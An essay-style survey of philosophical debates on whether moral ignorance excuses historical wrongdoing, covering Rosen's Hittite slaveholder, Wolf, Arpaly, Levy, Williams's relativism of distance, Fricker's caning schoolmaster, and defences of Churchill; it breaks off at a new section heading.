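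Real Hittites may have been less complacent than this. Their laws set a penalty of 20 shekels of silver for blinding a free person and 10 for blinding a slave, according to Milestone Documents' *Hittite Laws*. Hurting a slave was therefore an offence, though perhaps only against the owner. *Song of Liberation* (von Dassow 2019) describes a poem, written down in Hittite by scribes around 1400 BC, in which a god demands that a city free a captive people. Freeing one people is far from abolishing slavery, but a lord who knew the poem had at least come across the idea that a master might be in the wrong. No Hittite objection to slavery itself survives, though few slaves can have had the chance to write one down. Rosen's argument doesn't depend on the history, as long as somebody could be in the lord's position.

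### Rosen's regress

Rosen starts from ignorance of fact, which excuses people unless it is their own fault. Ed, who strays onto private land after watching for signs and seeing none, is not to blame for trespassing, even though he could have checked his route at the municipal office beforehand. People owe each other ordinary care, not every precaution they could possibly take. Rosen thinks that ignorance of moral principles excuses on the same terms. The argument he built on this, which Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, reconstructs in order to attack it, runs roughly as follows:

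1. Someone who does wrong in ignorance is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
2. He is to blame for his ignorance only if it came from an earlier failure to take proper care, such as failing to ask, check or stop and think, and only if he is to blame for that failure.
3. When he failed to take care, either he knew that he ought to take it or he did not.
4. If he did not know, step 1 applies again. He is to blame for the failure only if he is to blame for that further ignorance, which requires a still earlier failure, and so on.
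5. The series cannot go back for ever, because he has not been alive for ever.
6. So he is to blame for what he did in ignorance only if the series ends in a wrong that he committed knowingly.

Rosen calls knowingly doing wrong "clear-eyed akrasia". Akrasia is the Greek word for weakness of will, and it is clear-eyed when the person fully believes, while acting, that he ought to be doing something else. Step 2 reflects Rosen's view that we can't choose our beliefs directly, only what we do about them, such as whether to look something up.

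One of Rosen's examples is a surgeon who forgets to double-check a patient's chart and orders the wrong type of blood. She was not thinking about the chart, so she did not decide to skip the check. Rosen holds that she is to blame only if she did something wrong earlier, for example if she knew she was forgetful and knowingly failed to ask a colleague to remind her.

Suppose the lord sells two children away from their mother, not knowing that this is wrong. He hasn't ignored any argument against slavery, because nobody has offered him one. The wisest people he knows would tell him to go ahead. He might work out the truth if he thought for long enough, but he thinks about right and wrong as much as most people do, and nobody has to re-examine the foundations of morality before every decision. Even if he does have a duty to think harder, he is unaware of it.

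The slaveholder would be to blame if, say, a slave's weeping had once made him think he ought to reconsider, and he had gone hunting instead. His blame for a lifetime of slaveholding would then depend on that one choice. Another lord who treated his slaves the same way but never had the doubt would be blameless. Watson raised a similar difficulty about tracing Robert Harris's guilt back to his carelessness as a teenager. Rosen could reply that even the lord who went hunting is not to blame for much.

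Galen Strawson's case against responsibility also uses a regress, but his can never end, while Rosen's ends wherever somebody knowingly does wrong. Rosen's regress also has nothing to do with determinism, which he thinks leaves our capacities intact. A sugar cube in an airtight jar is still soluble, although it cannot dissolve there, and in the same way a thief whose actions are determined may still have the capacity not to steal. The lord's excuse therefore depends on his own ignorance, and evidence that he knew better would defeat it.

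Rosen accepts that ancient slaveholders could in principle have worked out the truth about slavery. He compares it to Fermat's Last Theorem, which anyone could in principle have proved, though we do not blame the mathematicians who failed to prove it for centuries. Unlike the mathematicians' failure, however, the slaveholders' failure had victims. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero holds that people must take more care over their beliefs when more is at stake. Mason objects that this helps only if the person realises how much is at stake; otherwise we are blaming him for missing what is obvious to us. Rosen's lord does know what is at stake for the two children, but he does not see that it gives him any reason to stop.

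### How far the excuse spreads

This excuse is hard to confine to antiquity. Rosen extends it to Smith, a typical American father in 1952, who saves to send his sons to college but not his daughters, because everyone he takes seriously thinks this is normal. When Smith comes to see how unfair he was, he should apologise, but Rosen thinks the daughters should not hold it against him.

Rosen then extends the argument to people who know the rules. In his example, Bonnie shoves aside a parent who is waiting in the rain with two small children, and takes their taxi. She knows that she has no right to it, but thinks other people's rights don't count for much. Rosen treats this as ignorance too, since she is mistaken about how strong her reasons are. He adds that a virus has rewired her brain to produce this opinion, and that she has since studied the arguments for morality and found them unconvincing.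 If the virus excuses her, he suggests, so might the ordinary causes that make other people selfish. The argument now resembles Pereboom's about Professor Plum, because it depends on treating a normal upbringing like interference with the brain. Compatibilists can accept the lord's excuse and still reject that comparison.

The blog post *On Rosen's MR Skepticism* (2009) summarises Rosen's 2004 conclusion that blame has to originate in a wrong done knowingly, and that we rarely have good enough grounds to be confident that anyone committed one. A man who gives in to temptation, for example, may have persuaded himself for the moment that it was all right. Unlike responsibility sceptics, Rosen allows that some people may deserve blame, but he thinks we can't tell who they are.

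Both parts of this are open to challenge. In *Skepticism about Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, Robison (2017) accepts that blame must trace back to akrasia but argues that Rosen's doubts would also apply to our judgements of praise. William FitzPatrick thinks we often do know that someone has acted against his own judgement. That seems right about ordinary life, where people frequently admit it.

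Rosen's argument, like the general plea from causation, would also excuse a critic of Columbus who honestly believes she is being fair to him.

Guerrero found a weak point in step 1. Harman illustrates it with Alice, who spoons white powder into Bob's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. It is cyanide, and Alice is plainly to blame for poisoning him, whether or not she is to blame for being unsure. So mere doubt does not excuse a wrongdoer, though a false belief may. A lord who half suspected that slavery was wrong, and could have managed without it, would be in Alice's position. A lord who had never considered the matter would have no doubts, but he might not believe that slavery was permissible either, so it is unclear whether step 1 applies to him.

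Even if the excuse covers only honest false beliefs, it covers more than most people would like. Harman mentions a man from a Mafia family who sincerely believes he owes nothing to outsiders and kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money. She finds it deeply implausible that he is blameless. That is implausible, but unlike the lord, who has never met anyone who disagrees with him, this man knows that other people reject his view.

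### JoJo and the Greeks

Susan Wolf's JoJo, whom Mason discussed alongside Robert Harris, is the son of Jo, a cruel dictator who kept the boy at his side. JoJo grew up to imprison and torture people on a whim. He endorses the desires he acts on, because when he considers what kind of man he wants to be, he wants to be like his father. On theories that make people responsible for whatever expresses their considered values, JoJo is fully responsible. Wolf (1987) disagrees in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, because JoJo's upbringing left him unable to see what is wrong with his values.

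Wolf calls the missing ability "sanity", the ability to recognise and appreciate the world for what it is, including what matters in it. She also uses it to answer the demand that responsible people must have created themselves. None of us did, but most of us can notice that some of our values are mistaken and correct them. According to Knowt's *Sanity and Responsibility Notes*, a student's summary of the essay, she extends the point to slaveowners and Nazis, whom she thinks we hold less responsible when their societies encouraged what they did.

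The lord would therefore plead that he lacked the ability to see that slavery was wrong, whereas Rosen has him plead that he took reasonable care. This defence is more like an exemption than an excuse, but it could apply only to slavery, since he could presumably see that it was wrong to break an oath or rob a neighbour. It also needs more evidence, because even if nobody in a society objected to slavery, some people may have had the ability to see the wrong without exercising it.

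Wolf relies on readers sharing her intuition about JoJo, but it is less common than she supposed. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010), report survey results that do not support her intuition. Like the surveys about determinism, these results do not settle whether she is right.

In 1982 Michael Slote made a similar claim about real people, the ancient Greeks. According to Benson's *Culture and Responsibility* (2001), Slote argued that their culture left them unable to know that slavery was wrong. But far more writing about slavery survives from the Greeks than from the Hittites, and some of it counts against him. *A moral test*, a blog post about Bernard Williams's *Shame and Necessity*, quotes an ancient line that "no one was ever born a slave by nature", since only chance enslaves the body. Aristotle knew that some people thought slavery unjust,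 and he tried to answer them.

Williams himself thinks most Greeks considered slavery neither just nor unjust. They believed their society could not function without it, and hoped that they and their families would never be enslaved. If he is right, Slote is wrong about what kept them from seeing that slavery was unjust. Someone who thinks an arrangement is unavoidable has little reason to ask whether it is fair, even if he is capable of answering.

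### Affected ignorance

Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1994 that philosophers are too quick to believe that people could not have known better. Often the only evidence is that they did not know, which is just as consistent with their having chosen not to know. Free Greeks lived off the work of slaves and so had a motive not to ask whether slavery was wrong. If they chose not to find out what they could have, their ignorance was affected. Moody-Adams also objects to the idea that a culture makes people do wrong. A culture cannot act by itself, and it survives only because individuals choose to carry it on.

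Mason and Wilson (2017), in *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance*, illustrate affected ignorance with a tabloid editor. She demands scoops, never asks how her reporters get them, and cuts short any conversation in which somebody might mention phone hacking. She really is ignorant of a great deal, but only because she has made sure not to find out.

Many powerful people are like this editor. But having a motive to look away does not show that someone did. Benson points out that Aristotle, who benefited from slavery, tried to examine it and still concluded that some people were slaves by nature. Slavery may also have limited the evidence he saw, because an aristocrat who never worked beside slaves would have seen little of what they were capable of.

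Benson's better example is a man born into slavery in ancient Greece who thinks that slavery is more or less legitimate. Like Aristotle, he has little to gain by questioning it. But he has grown up thinking of himself as another man's equipment, among people who take slavery for a fact of nature, and it is hard to believe that he chooses not to know better. Moody-Adams might forgive him because criticism was so difficult, but Benson replies that we forgive people only for what they are to blame for. He thinks we should ask whether it would be fair to expect this man to know better, and it plainly would not be.

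Some moral mistakes have no obvious motive. In *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"*, Arpaly mentions the belief that masturbation is wrong, which Kant shared and which led adults to treat children cruelly. Most people who believed it had learned it from others and never heard anyone question it. She calls such mistakes honest, and thinks anyone who denies they exist needs to prove it.

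Arpaly is less willing to accept factual beliefs as excuses, because people would often act the same way without them. A violent homophobe who learned that homosexuality is not a disease, for example, would find another reason for his violence, so the belief never explained it. Defenders of racial slavery often relied on similar beliefs. Rosen avoids this problem by choosing an ancient slaveholder, who has no theory that his slaves are inferior.

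The lord profits from slavery, but unlike the editor, he has no one with awkward information to avoid except his slaves. A lord who arranged to be out when the trader came for the children would resemble the editor. But by staying home he would only have learned how much they suffered, which Rosen's lord already knows. Affected ignorance may explain many real slaveholders, but not Rosen's lord.

In *Inabilities, Excuses and Exemptions*, Botting (2015) agrees with Moody-Adams that inability does not generally excuse, but thinks this has nothing to do with affected ignorance. In his view, individuals have responsibilities because they belong to certain groups and take part in what those groups do. This could explain why the lord owes his slaves something once he learns the truth, but it is harder to see why he would be to blame before then for being born into a slaveholding class.

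### Quality of will

Harman thinks that the lord's ignorance, however honest, does not excuse him. Both sides agree that Anne is blameless when she stirs cyanide into Bill's coffee, faultlessly believing that it is sugar. Rosen would say she is blameless because her false belief is innocent and her act would have been fine if that belief had been true. This explanation would make the lord innocent too. Harman says instead that Anne is blameless because nothing in her mind could justify blaming her, since she has no idea that she is harming anyone or taking a risk. The lord knows that he is enslaving people, and Harman holds that "knowingly enslaving someone is itself blameworthy".

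This rests on the idea that blame depends on quality of will, the concern or disregard for others that an act expresses. Arpaly distinguishes caring about morality as such from caring about what makes acts right or wrong, such as whether people suffer. Her main example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, a white boy who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes that he is stealing from Jim's owner and ought to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance, he finds he can't. On Arpaly's reading, he has come to see that Jim is a person like himself, and he acts for that reason without realising that it is a moral one. She thinks he deserves our esteem.

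She uses this to argue against Rosen's position. Honest ignorance of fact cancels credit as well as blame. If you buy a trinket without knowing that the shop gives its profits to charity, you deserve no credit for helping. If moral ignorance worked the same way, Huck would deserve no credit for helping Jim, because he did not know that it was right. He does deserve credit, so moral ignorance must work differently.

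This argument is persuasive about Huck but less conclusive about the lord. Huck responded to something he could see, but the lord may never have had a fair chance to see what he missed. Fairness matters more for blame than for esteem because blame exposes people to harsh treatment, so someone could admire Huck and still excuse the lord. Arpaly would say that the lord did see what makes slavery wrong, namely suffering, because he knew that his slaves suffered.

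How he behaved would then matter more than what he believed. A lord who sells the children to pay for a feast shows contempt for them, whatever he thinks about slavery. A lord who believes the gods assigned them to him, but pities them and keeps families together even when it loses him money, shows considerable concern for them despite his mistake. Quality of will seems to give the right answer about both men, but it condemns the second much less, even though he is as ignorant as the first. Hartford defends a similar conclusion, arguing that on quality-of-will theories moral ignorance can excuse in the same way as factual ignorance.

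Harman answers the complaint about fairness in two ways. First, she thinks that people who know the ordinary facts about what they are doing often have enough evidence that it is wrong, though she admits that this is controversial and doesn't defend it. Second, she accepts that some people are to blame even if all their evidence justified their false beliefs. They had bad moral luck, because their circumstances made them worse people. This brings us back to Harris and to step 2 of Galen Strawson's argument, because if it is unfair to blame a man for a character his father gave him, it is hardly fairer to blame him for one he got from his whole society.

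Mason tries to avoid choosing between Rosen and Harman by distinguishing two kinds of blameworthiness. Ordinary blameworthiness requires the person to know that he is doing wrong. Objective blameworthiness requires only a bad will, and moral ignorance can be a sign of one. A childhood like Harris's can undermine objective blameworthiness. The lord is not blameworthy in the ordinary sense, and whether he is in the objective sense depends on whether growing up among slaveholders is unfortunate in the way that being Jo's son is. It seems to be, at least as far as slavery is concerned.

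### Ignorance that comes from vice

In *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance*, Mason and Wilson accept that a man like Smith, who loves his daughters and means well, may show no bad will when he spends the money on his sons. They look instead at how he became ignorant. They define a vice as a character trait that involves either wanting something bad or caring too little about something good. A moral-epistemic vice involves caring too little about both other people and the truth. Someone whose ignorance comes from such a vice is to blame for it, even if he never knowingly neglected a duty to find out. They suggest that two common families of these vices are arrogance, which comes from a wish to feel important, and laziness, which comes from a wish for comfort.

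They argue that a person can be blamed for his ignorance even if nearly everyone in his society shared it. Most people could have the same vice, just as most wealthy people might give too little to the poor. Difficulty in seeing the truth doesn't always excuse him either. Sometimes the truth is difficult to see only because he is too arrogant to listen, and we blame him for that arrogance.

How well this works depends on how much evidence people had. If they had plenty, vice is often the best explanation for their persistent ignorance. If they had none, even a humble and curious man would have remained ignorant, so we can't tell whether vice was responsible. For cases in between, Mason and Wilson look at the people who did see the truth. If those people had no better information than their neighbours, they may have seen it because they cared more.

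The Hittite lord could see his slaves' suffering, but no known Hittite took such suffering as a reason to give up slavery, so we have nobody to compare him with. He may have been arrogant, or he may have thought about slavery as carefully as anyone could. We can make the comparison for Columbus because some of his contemporaries objected.

### Whether people can rise above their surroundings

Harman and Moody-Adams assume that ordinary people can see past what their society teaches them. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *Moral ignorance and the social nature of responsible agency*, doubts that we have any general capacity for such "moral transcendence". He thinks responding to moral reasons is a skill, which people learn from those around them. People also learn from their society which facts matter morally, through what the philosopher Barbara Herman calls rules of moral salience. These rules determine,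 for example, whose suffering counts as a complaint and which inequalities need a justification.

Knowing all the facts may not be enough to recognize a wrong. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, men who made unwelcome advances at work could see that women were uncomfortable, but neither they nor the women could clearly understand the advances as a serious wrong. People had to develop the concept together, and one man thinking alone would probably not have managed it.

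Rudy-Hiller's experimental evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who studied the culture of honour in the American South. An accomplice bumped into male students in a hallway and swore at them. The insulted southerners were more likely than northerners to react angrily and to write a violent ending to a story, and their cortisol and testosterone levels were higher. Upbringing evidently affects what people experience as an insult. But the experiment does not show that the southerners were unable to restrain themselves, let alone that they could not have come to think differently about honour.

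The parallel with harassment is also imperfect, because nobody needs a new concept to understand a mother screaming for her children. Still, the lord understands that she is suffering but not that he is wronging her, and nothing in his society helps him see this. Rudy-Hiller thinks such people are to blame if they had a fair opportunity to know better, which depends largely on whether anyone around them was criticising the practice. On this test the lord is probably not to blame.

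The first critics of slavery are difficult for this theory to explain, though. Davis, in *Re-Examining the Problem of Slavery in Western Culture*, asks why a small number of people came to see the full horror of slavery after centuries of blindness, and felt driven to attack it. If moral skills come only from one's society, nobody should have been able to see this. Rudy-Hiller can say that the critics worked together and drew on neglected parts of their own traditions, such as the belief that all people are children of God. That is plausible, but a great many people had the same traditions and never used them to criticize slavery.

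### Levy's puzzle

In *Does moral ignorance excuse?* (Levy 2024), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that if people who did terrible things in the past were not fully ignorant, we have to explain how they could have behaved so badly. In a blog post with the same title, he uses two English slave traders, Edward Colston and John Hawkins, as examples. He leaves out Columbus because the puzzle is about people whose contemporaries thought them worthy of statues, and Columbus appears to have struck even his contemporaries as barbarous.

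If ancient slaveholders were worse people than we are, either the difference is a mystery or something made us better, such as greater wealth, better communication or institutions that make it safe to trust strangers. Neither we nor they are responsible for these things, so Levy thinks this explanation excuses the slaveholders. If they were no worse than we are, we would do what they did given the opportunity and the chance to get away with it, so we have no standing to blame them.

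The part about worse people proves too much. If causes outside a person's control always excused a bad character, they would excuse everyone, as in the general argument. To give past people a special excuse, Levy would have to show that poverty and distrust took away some ability that we have. He might be able to show this, but explaining why they cared less about strangers would not be enough.

One reader made a related objection in the comments about Eric, who is unkind because he grew up in a culture that never taught him to notice other people's feelings. The reader asked what more we could need to blame him. Levy agreed that Eric is a worse person for it, but denied that he must therefore deserve blame, meaning an attitude that can justify harsh treatment. So Levy's conclusion may not affect the milder kinds of blame that Pereboom would keep. Another reader suggested that difficult conditions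 might reduce blame without removing it. Levy accepted this, but took the statues as evidence that people at the time did not take objections to the slave trade seriously enough for slave traders to deserve much blame.

It isn't mysterious when people no worse than us knowingly do wrong. Arpaly imagines a vegan named Vera whose friends agree that they ought to give up meat but like it too much to stop. They are neither ignorant nor unusually wicked. They do what everybody does, and Vera goes to dinner with them without feeling angry. Many slaveholders may have lived with slavery in the same way, as Thomas Jefferson did when he called it wrong but kept his slaves.

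Arpaly offers two explanations of Vera's leniency. Perhaps we judge people as baseball teams judge players, by how much better or worse they are than a readily available replacement. If blame is only this comparison, people who behaved like everyone else really are less to blame. Or perhaps anger depends on surprise, and we find it hard to be angry about what we fully expect. In that case, our leniency is no evidence of what anyone deserves. She notices that people who are unsure whether moral ignorance excuses become harsher when they hear a vivid account of the wrong. In Rosen's example of the lord, the slaves have no names and say nothing, so we should be wary of our reaction to it.

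Levy's claim about standing has some force against people who congratulate themselves on never having owned slaves. But it depends on what we would have done in circumstances we have never faced, which is mostly guesswork. It also seems too strict. A soldier who suspects he would have run away in his comrade's place can still resent the comrade for running and leaving him to die. And even if we lacked standing, the lord would not be blameless, because other people may have it. The mother whose children he sold, for example, could blame him without proving that she would have been a better master.

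## The schoolmaster who caned his pupils and blame across time

Rosen's Hittite lord died more than three thousand years ago, but many people alive today remember a teacher who beat them and saw nothing wrong with it. Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams’ Relativism of Distance*, imagines such a schoolmaster, who taught two or three decades before she was writing. He regularly caned boys as a punishment, which we would now call assault. He didn't enjoy it or overdo it, and he wasn't deceiving himself about it. Like almost everyone around him, he thought caning was a proper part of school discipline, and perhaps good for the boys.

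The schoolmaster's world is not hard to imagine, so distance in time can't excuse him. Bernard Williams thought that moral appraisal loses its point for societies too remote for us to live as they did. That would protect a medieval samurai from our judgement but not, it seems, the schoolmaster. Miranda Fricker thinks blame is inappropriate when a wrongdoer followed the ordinary moral thinking of the time, however recent. She would therefore not blame the schoolmaster, although she thinks the caning was wrong.

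### Williams's relativism of distance

Williams rejected the usual kinds of relativism. The kind he called "vulgar" holds that "right" only means "right for a given society", and that it is therefore wrong to judge another society's values. This contradicts itself, because the "wrong" in the conclusion is meant to apply to everybody. A more careful relativist says only that each society's values are right for that society. Williams thought this view always comes too early or too late. Before two societies meet, neither is thinking about the other, and once they have met, they have to work out how to deal with each other.

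Williams's own view depends on a contrast between real and notional confrontations. Our confrontation with another society's outlook is real if that outlook is a real option for us, meaning that a group of us could adopt it in our actual circumstances without losing our grip on reality or deceiving ourselves on a large scale. Otherwise it is notional. Our confrontation with the outlook of a Bronze Age chief or a samurai is notional, because nobody today can live as one. Williams held that words like "good" and "wrong" belong only in real confrontations. He accepted that the contrast was a matter of degree, and he thought that nearly all confrontations between living societies are now real.

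Williams said little about why judgement should lose its point, except that a notional confrontation lacks the connection with our own concerns that gives appraisal its substance. He imagined Kant at the court of King Arthur, disapproving of its injustices, and asked what difference this could make to anyone's ethical thinking. He also described a nervous liberal who reasons that if liberalism is correct, it must apply to everyone who ever lived, so everyone who was not a liberal must have been bad or stupid. Since that is foolish, the liberal concludes that liberalism is not correct. Williams thought the liberal should instead stop believing that a correct morality applies to all times. But the liberal could also avoid the conclusion by saying that serfdom was wrong in every century, without saying that everyone who put up with it was bad or stupid.

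Williams made an exception for justice. He thought we can call a remote society unjust, partly because our ideas about social justice have recognisable roots in the past. We can also assess whether a whole society was just without raising "the unhelpful question of whether anyone was to blame". This resembles E. H. Carr's advice to condemn slavery but not individual slave-owners.

### Whether distance can limit judgement

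Fricker argues that the test for a real option is far stricter than Williams realised. To live as the Victorians did, a group of us would have to believe sincerely that women should not vate and feel ashamed of showing our ankles, and we could only pretend to. So the Victorian outlook is not a real option, and Williams would have to stop judging the Victorians, which he never intended. Even the schoolmaster might be beyond judgement in a country that has outlawed caning, because teachers there could hardly go back to it with a clear conscience. The test also fails for the present. Williams wanted to allow judgements of every living society, but Fricker doubts that a group of Western liberals could sincerely adopt the morality of a Yemeni village.

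He might answer that we have to judge living societies because we have to decide how to treat them. But we have no dealings with the Victorians either. Williams wrote that the past is not within our causal reach, which is as true of 1890 as of the Bronze Age.

It is also unclear why being able to adopt an outlook should matter. Williams himself said that people who do not practise human sacrifice can be horrified by a living society that does, without misunderstanding it, because they see a captive being deliberately killed. Fricker asks why we can't say the same about a sacrifice in the remote past. The exception for justice makes this question harder to avoid, since many of our other moral concepts, such as cruelty, also have roots in the past. Her objections seem right about wrongness, because the captive was killed whether or not we could adopt the killers' outlook.

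Philosophical Disquisitions' *Can We Morally Judge the Past?* (2020) summarises similar objections by George Crowder. He adds that some moral traditions, especially religious ones, last for centuries, so we share values with people from the distant past. If so, a fifteenth-century Catholic like Columbus is less remote from us than we might expect. Crowder also thinks judging the past can guide the living. When Jewish communities say "never again" about the Holocaust, they are deciding what to prevent as well as blaming the Nazis.

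*Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment* (Gray 2024) defends Williams, stressing that he allows us to judge living societies and the recent past, and that where judgement is out of place he recommends silence, not approval. Gray also offers a new interpretation of what Williams meant by an "outlook", and argues that it allows him to answer Fricker's objections. If an outlook is less than a whole way of life, we might well be able to judge the Victorians, since we share many of their values even though we could not live as they did. That would help Williams draw the line where he wanted it, but he would still need to explain why there should be a line.

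### Fricker's relativism of blame

Fricker suspects that Williams's real worry was blame, and she thinks this part of his view is worth keeping. Her own rule is that blame is inappropriate if an act results from "a structurally caused inability to form the requisite moral thought". By "structural" she means roughly historical or cultural. In any period, some moral thinking is routine, and ordinary people can be held to it. A few people think beyond the routine, and she calls their insights exceptional.

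The schoolmaster followed the routine thinking of his day, so he is not to blame. Suppose a colleague realized that caning was brutal but kept doing it. Fricker would judge the colleague by his exceptional insight and call him blameworthy, though he might have been so afraid of losing his job that we would hardly blame him in practice. She would also blame a teacher today who beats children because he is too obtuse to see the brutality that everyone around him can see. Fricker blames Henry VIII for having Anne Boleyn put to death, because people in his day already knew that it was wrong to kill a disappointing wife.

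Fricker's excuse is narrower than Rosen's, which covers anyone who took reasonable care. She excuses only people who could not have found the right answer because of their time or culture. If someone could have found it but reasoned badly, she blames him even if he did his best.

Blame then depends heavily on whether an inability is structural or personal, and that distinction is hard to defend. Fricker bases her rule on the principle that "ought" implies "can". But the obtuse modern teacher can't see the point either, so if inability excuses, it should excuse him too. Fricker also blames a man who canes boys because he was beaten as a child and came to think it normal, though he didn't choose his childhood any more than the original schoolmaster chose his century. By this standard Robert Harris's upbringing would count as personal, and he would remain blameworthy, with some mitigation. Fricker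 accepts that luck plays a part here and that the distinction is vague. She leaves open whether a boy raised among gangs on a housing estate has a structural excuse.

She could put less weight on ability and more on what we can reasonably expect of people. We expect a teacher today to know that caning is wrong because his colleagues know it, and we could not have expected this of the schoolmaster. That would explain why determinism does not make her rule excuse everyone. Earlier causes may have fixed what both men thought, but only the teacher today had people around him who could have corrected him. The drawback is that a man's blameworthiness then depends partly on who he happened to have around him, which will not satisfy anyone persuaded by Galen Strawson's argument.

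It also matters whose thinking counts as routine. Fricker imagines a boy telling the schoolmaster he has no right to beat him, and asks whether one such protest, or five, or ten, would change what we can expect of the man. She thinks there is no general answer. But the boys had probably always objected, and adults dismissed their objections because they were boys. If only the opinions of people with authority count as routine, a group has a better excuse the more thoroughly it ignores its victims. It would be fairer to say that the schoolmaster had heard the objection many times, and to ask whether he had any good reason to dismiss it.

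### Disappointment and minimal blame

Fricker thinks we can criticise the schoolmaster without blaming him. If he is still caning boys a few years later, when more and more people call it cruel, she still would not blame him, because the new view is not yet routine. But it is available to him, and he is too complacent to consider it. She calls the right response "moral-epistemic disappointment". It is a criticism of him as well as of what he did, because he has shown a lack of moral imagination. After he retires, he might feel this disappointment in himself, which would be more than regret at having done harm through no fault of his own, but less than self-blame.

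Disappointment is a useful category, since people often feel let down by someone without wanting to call him to account. It also fits people who lived when opinion was starting to change, when a plea of ignorance is hardest to assess. But it is difficult to separate from blame, especially given Fricker's more recent work.

In the draft lecture *Minimalist Blame*, Fricker (2025) defines blame as finding fault with someone from what she calls the Active Accusatory Stance. A passenger on a crowded bus who notices that a man has failed to give up his seat, then goes back to her book, has judged him blameworthy without blaming him. To blame him, she must also accuse him, aloud or silently, so that he has something to answer for. Blame does not require anger. Someone who reads that a foreign king has ruined his country through corruption can blame the king calmly.

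Fricker thinks the purpose of blame is to make the wrongdoer understand what he has done. In her example, from Jane Austen's *Emma*, Mr Knightley tells Emma how cruelly she has mocked the impoverished Miss Bates, and continues until she stops making excuses and feels remorse. Remorse hurts, but Fricker denies that seeing the truth about their own conduct can harm people. She concludes that this kind of blame does not need to be justified by basic desert.

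Responsibility sceptics should find this attractive, though they may doubt the last step. Fricker herself says that an accusation stings even when it is mistaken, and deliberately causing someone pain seems to need some justification whether or not we call it harm. The hope that the person will learn something may be enough. A former pupil could have this conversation with the schoolmaster if he is still alive, but no one can have it with Henry VIII. According to Fricker's earlier paper, blame can also help us make sense of our own history, but that use does not require a reply from the king.

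The new definition also makes disappointment harder to tell apart from blame. Fricker now says that blame can take the form of disappointment, and she had already described the complacent schoolmaster as having a failing. If we calmly find fault with him, only the lack of an accusation could keep this from being blame. Yet "You should have listened" sounds like an accusation. She could reply that we are only sorry he did not listen, but then disappointment becomes much milder than the criticism she first described.

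### Three ways to say "it was a different time"

Most people who defend historical figures have not read Williams or Fricker. In *It was a Different Time*, Archer and Matheson try to find the best version of the arguments these people make. Their main example is Winston Churchill, whom a British television poll named the greatest Briton of all time in 2002. During the Bengal famine of 1943, Archer and Matheson write, he ordered India to keep exporting food and sent supplies meant for Bengal to soldiers and stockpiles that already had plenty. They put the deaths at between 1.5 and 3 million. The historian Andrew Roberts argues that Churchill should keep his statue in Parliament Square because it is "unfair to natural justice" to judge people of the past by today's morals. Archer and Matheson quote very similar defences of Columbus.

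On their first reading, standards of right and wrong are relative to a period. The standards that were dominant when Churchill acted would then settle whether he acted wrongly. This has the usual drawbacks of relativism, since it would clear any slave owner or torturer whose society approved and leave us unable to praise those who resisted. It also needs some care about whose standards to use, because the starving Bengalis lived at the same time as Churchill. Archer and Matheson's main objection is a dilemma, which can be set out like this:

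1. A moral judgement of an act is true only if it fits the standards that are dominant when the act takes place.
2. To call Churchill's critics unfair is to make a moral judgement of something they are doing now.
3. So the complaint is true only if today's dominant standards say that it is unfair to judge the dead in this way.
4. Churchill's defenders usually complain that today's dominant standards encourage it.
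5. So if they are right about today's standards, their own theory makes their complaint false.

A relativist could instead give up the complaint of unfairness, but then the theory would no longer explain what people like Roberts are saying. He could accept this and say that the critics are mistaken rather than unfair. That is consistent, but he would have to admit that today's critics are doing nothing wrong by their own society's standards. He might also say that it is unfair to blame Churchill for failing to do more than his society required, but Archer and Matheson point out that this is really a claim about blame.

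On Archer and Matheson's second reading, the acts were wrong but the ignorance of the age excuses the people who committed them. This is Fricker's view, and they illustrate it with an eighteenth-century teacher who hits his pupils. It explains why blame would be unfair, and it lets Roberts admit that Churchill was a racist. Archer and Matheson still find it inadequate. First, a man who is not to blame for a famine may still be a strange choice for a banknote. Second, the excuse leaves out Churchill's achievements, which his admirers want to weigh against his wrongs. Third, a prime minister helps to form his society's opinions, so he has less right than an ordinary citizen to use the excuse that he merely shared them.

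Two of these objections matter only if the aim is to keep the statue. A defender who says Churchill could not have known better does not need to mention his achievements. The objection about influence is more serious. There is also direct evidence against ignorance in this case. The Viceroy of India called Churchill's attitude to the famine "negligent, hostile and contemptuous" at the time, so it would be odd to excuse Churchill on the ground that nobody around him could see the problem.

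### Whether ideals change with the times

Archer and Matheson prefer the third reading, which concerns admiration. They borrow the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's account, on which admiring someone means seeing that person as living up to an ideal. Many ideals belong to social roles. Every society may expect a good teacher to care about educating children, but a society that values discipline will fill in the details differently from one that values creativity. Archer and Matheson think that what makes a teacher ideal really does differ between the two societies.

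They say that we can admire someone from another time only if the person lived up to an ideal of his own society and that ideal overlaps enough with ours. Churchill might meet the first condition if the British ideal of a heroic leader in the 1940s was compatible with disregard for the lives of colonial subjects. Whether he meets the second depends on how far our ideal has changed, so he could have been admirable in the 1980s but not now, even though his acts were equally wrong throughout. This reading avoids the dilemma about fairness because it does not make fairness relative to a period.

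The schoolmaster who caned his pupils may also have been devoted to them, patient with slow learners and scrupulously fair, and in his day caning would not have counted against him. We can still admire much about him without a theory that ideals change. We can say that he had several virtues and one bad practice, and judge all of them by our own standards.

The condition about overlap creates a larger problem. Churchill's defenders ask us not to judge him by today's standards, but on this account today's ideals can rule out admiration for anyone. The two sides would probably agree that he was brave in 1940 and that modern leaders should be brave. They disagree about whether the famine disqualifies him, and we cannot settle that by measuring the overlap until we have decided how much the famine matters. Archer and Matheson, who themselves side with Churchill's critics, think it is a merit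 of their view that it locates the disagreement here. They may be right about where it lies, but the defence then gives us no separate reason to go easy on Churchill.

The first condition also has a problem, because popular admiration does not prove that someone met a genuine ideal. Archer and Matheson concede that many people mistakenly admired Hitler and Stalin. Something other than the opinion of the time must therefore decide which ideals are genuine. A standard that rules out Hitler might also rule out an ideal of leadership that allowed millions of colonial subjects to starve. The Bengalis whom Churchill's government ruled had ideals of leadership too.

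Even if these problems could be fixed, the third reading would not protect anyone from blame. Archer and Matheson say that a man can be to blame for terrible acts and still embody the heroic ideal of his time. This reading may therefore help someone who wants to keep a statue of Columbus, but not someone who thinks it is unfair to condemn him.

### Experiments on time and blame

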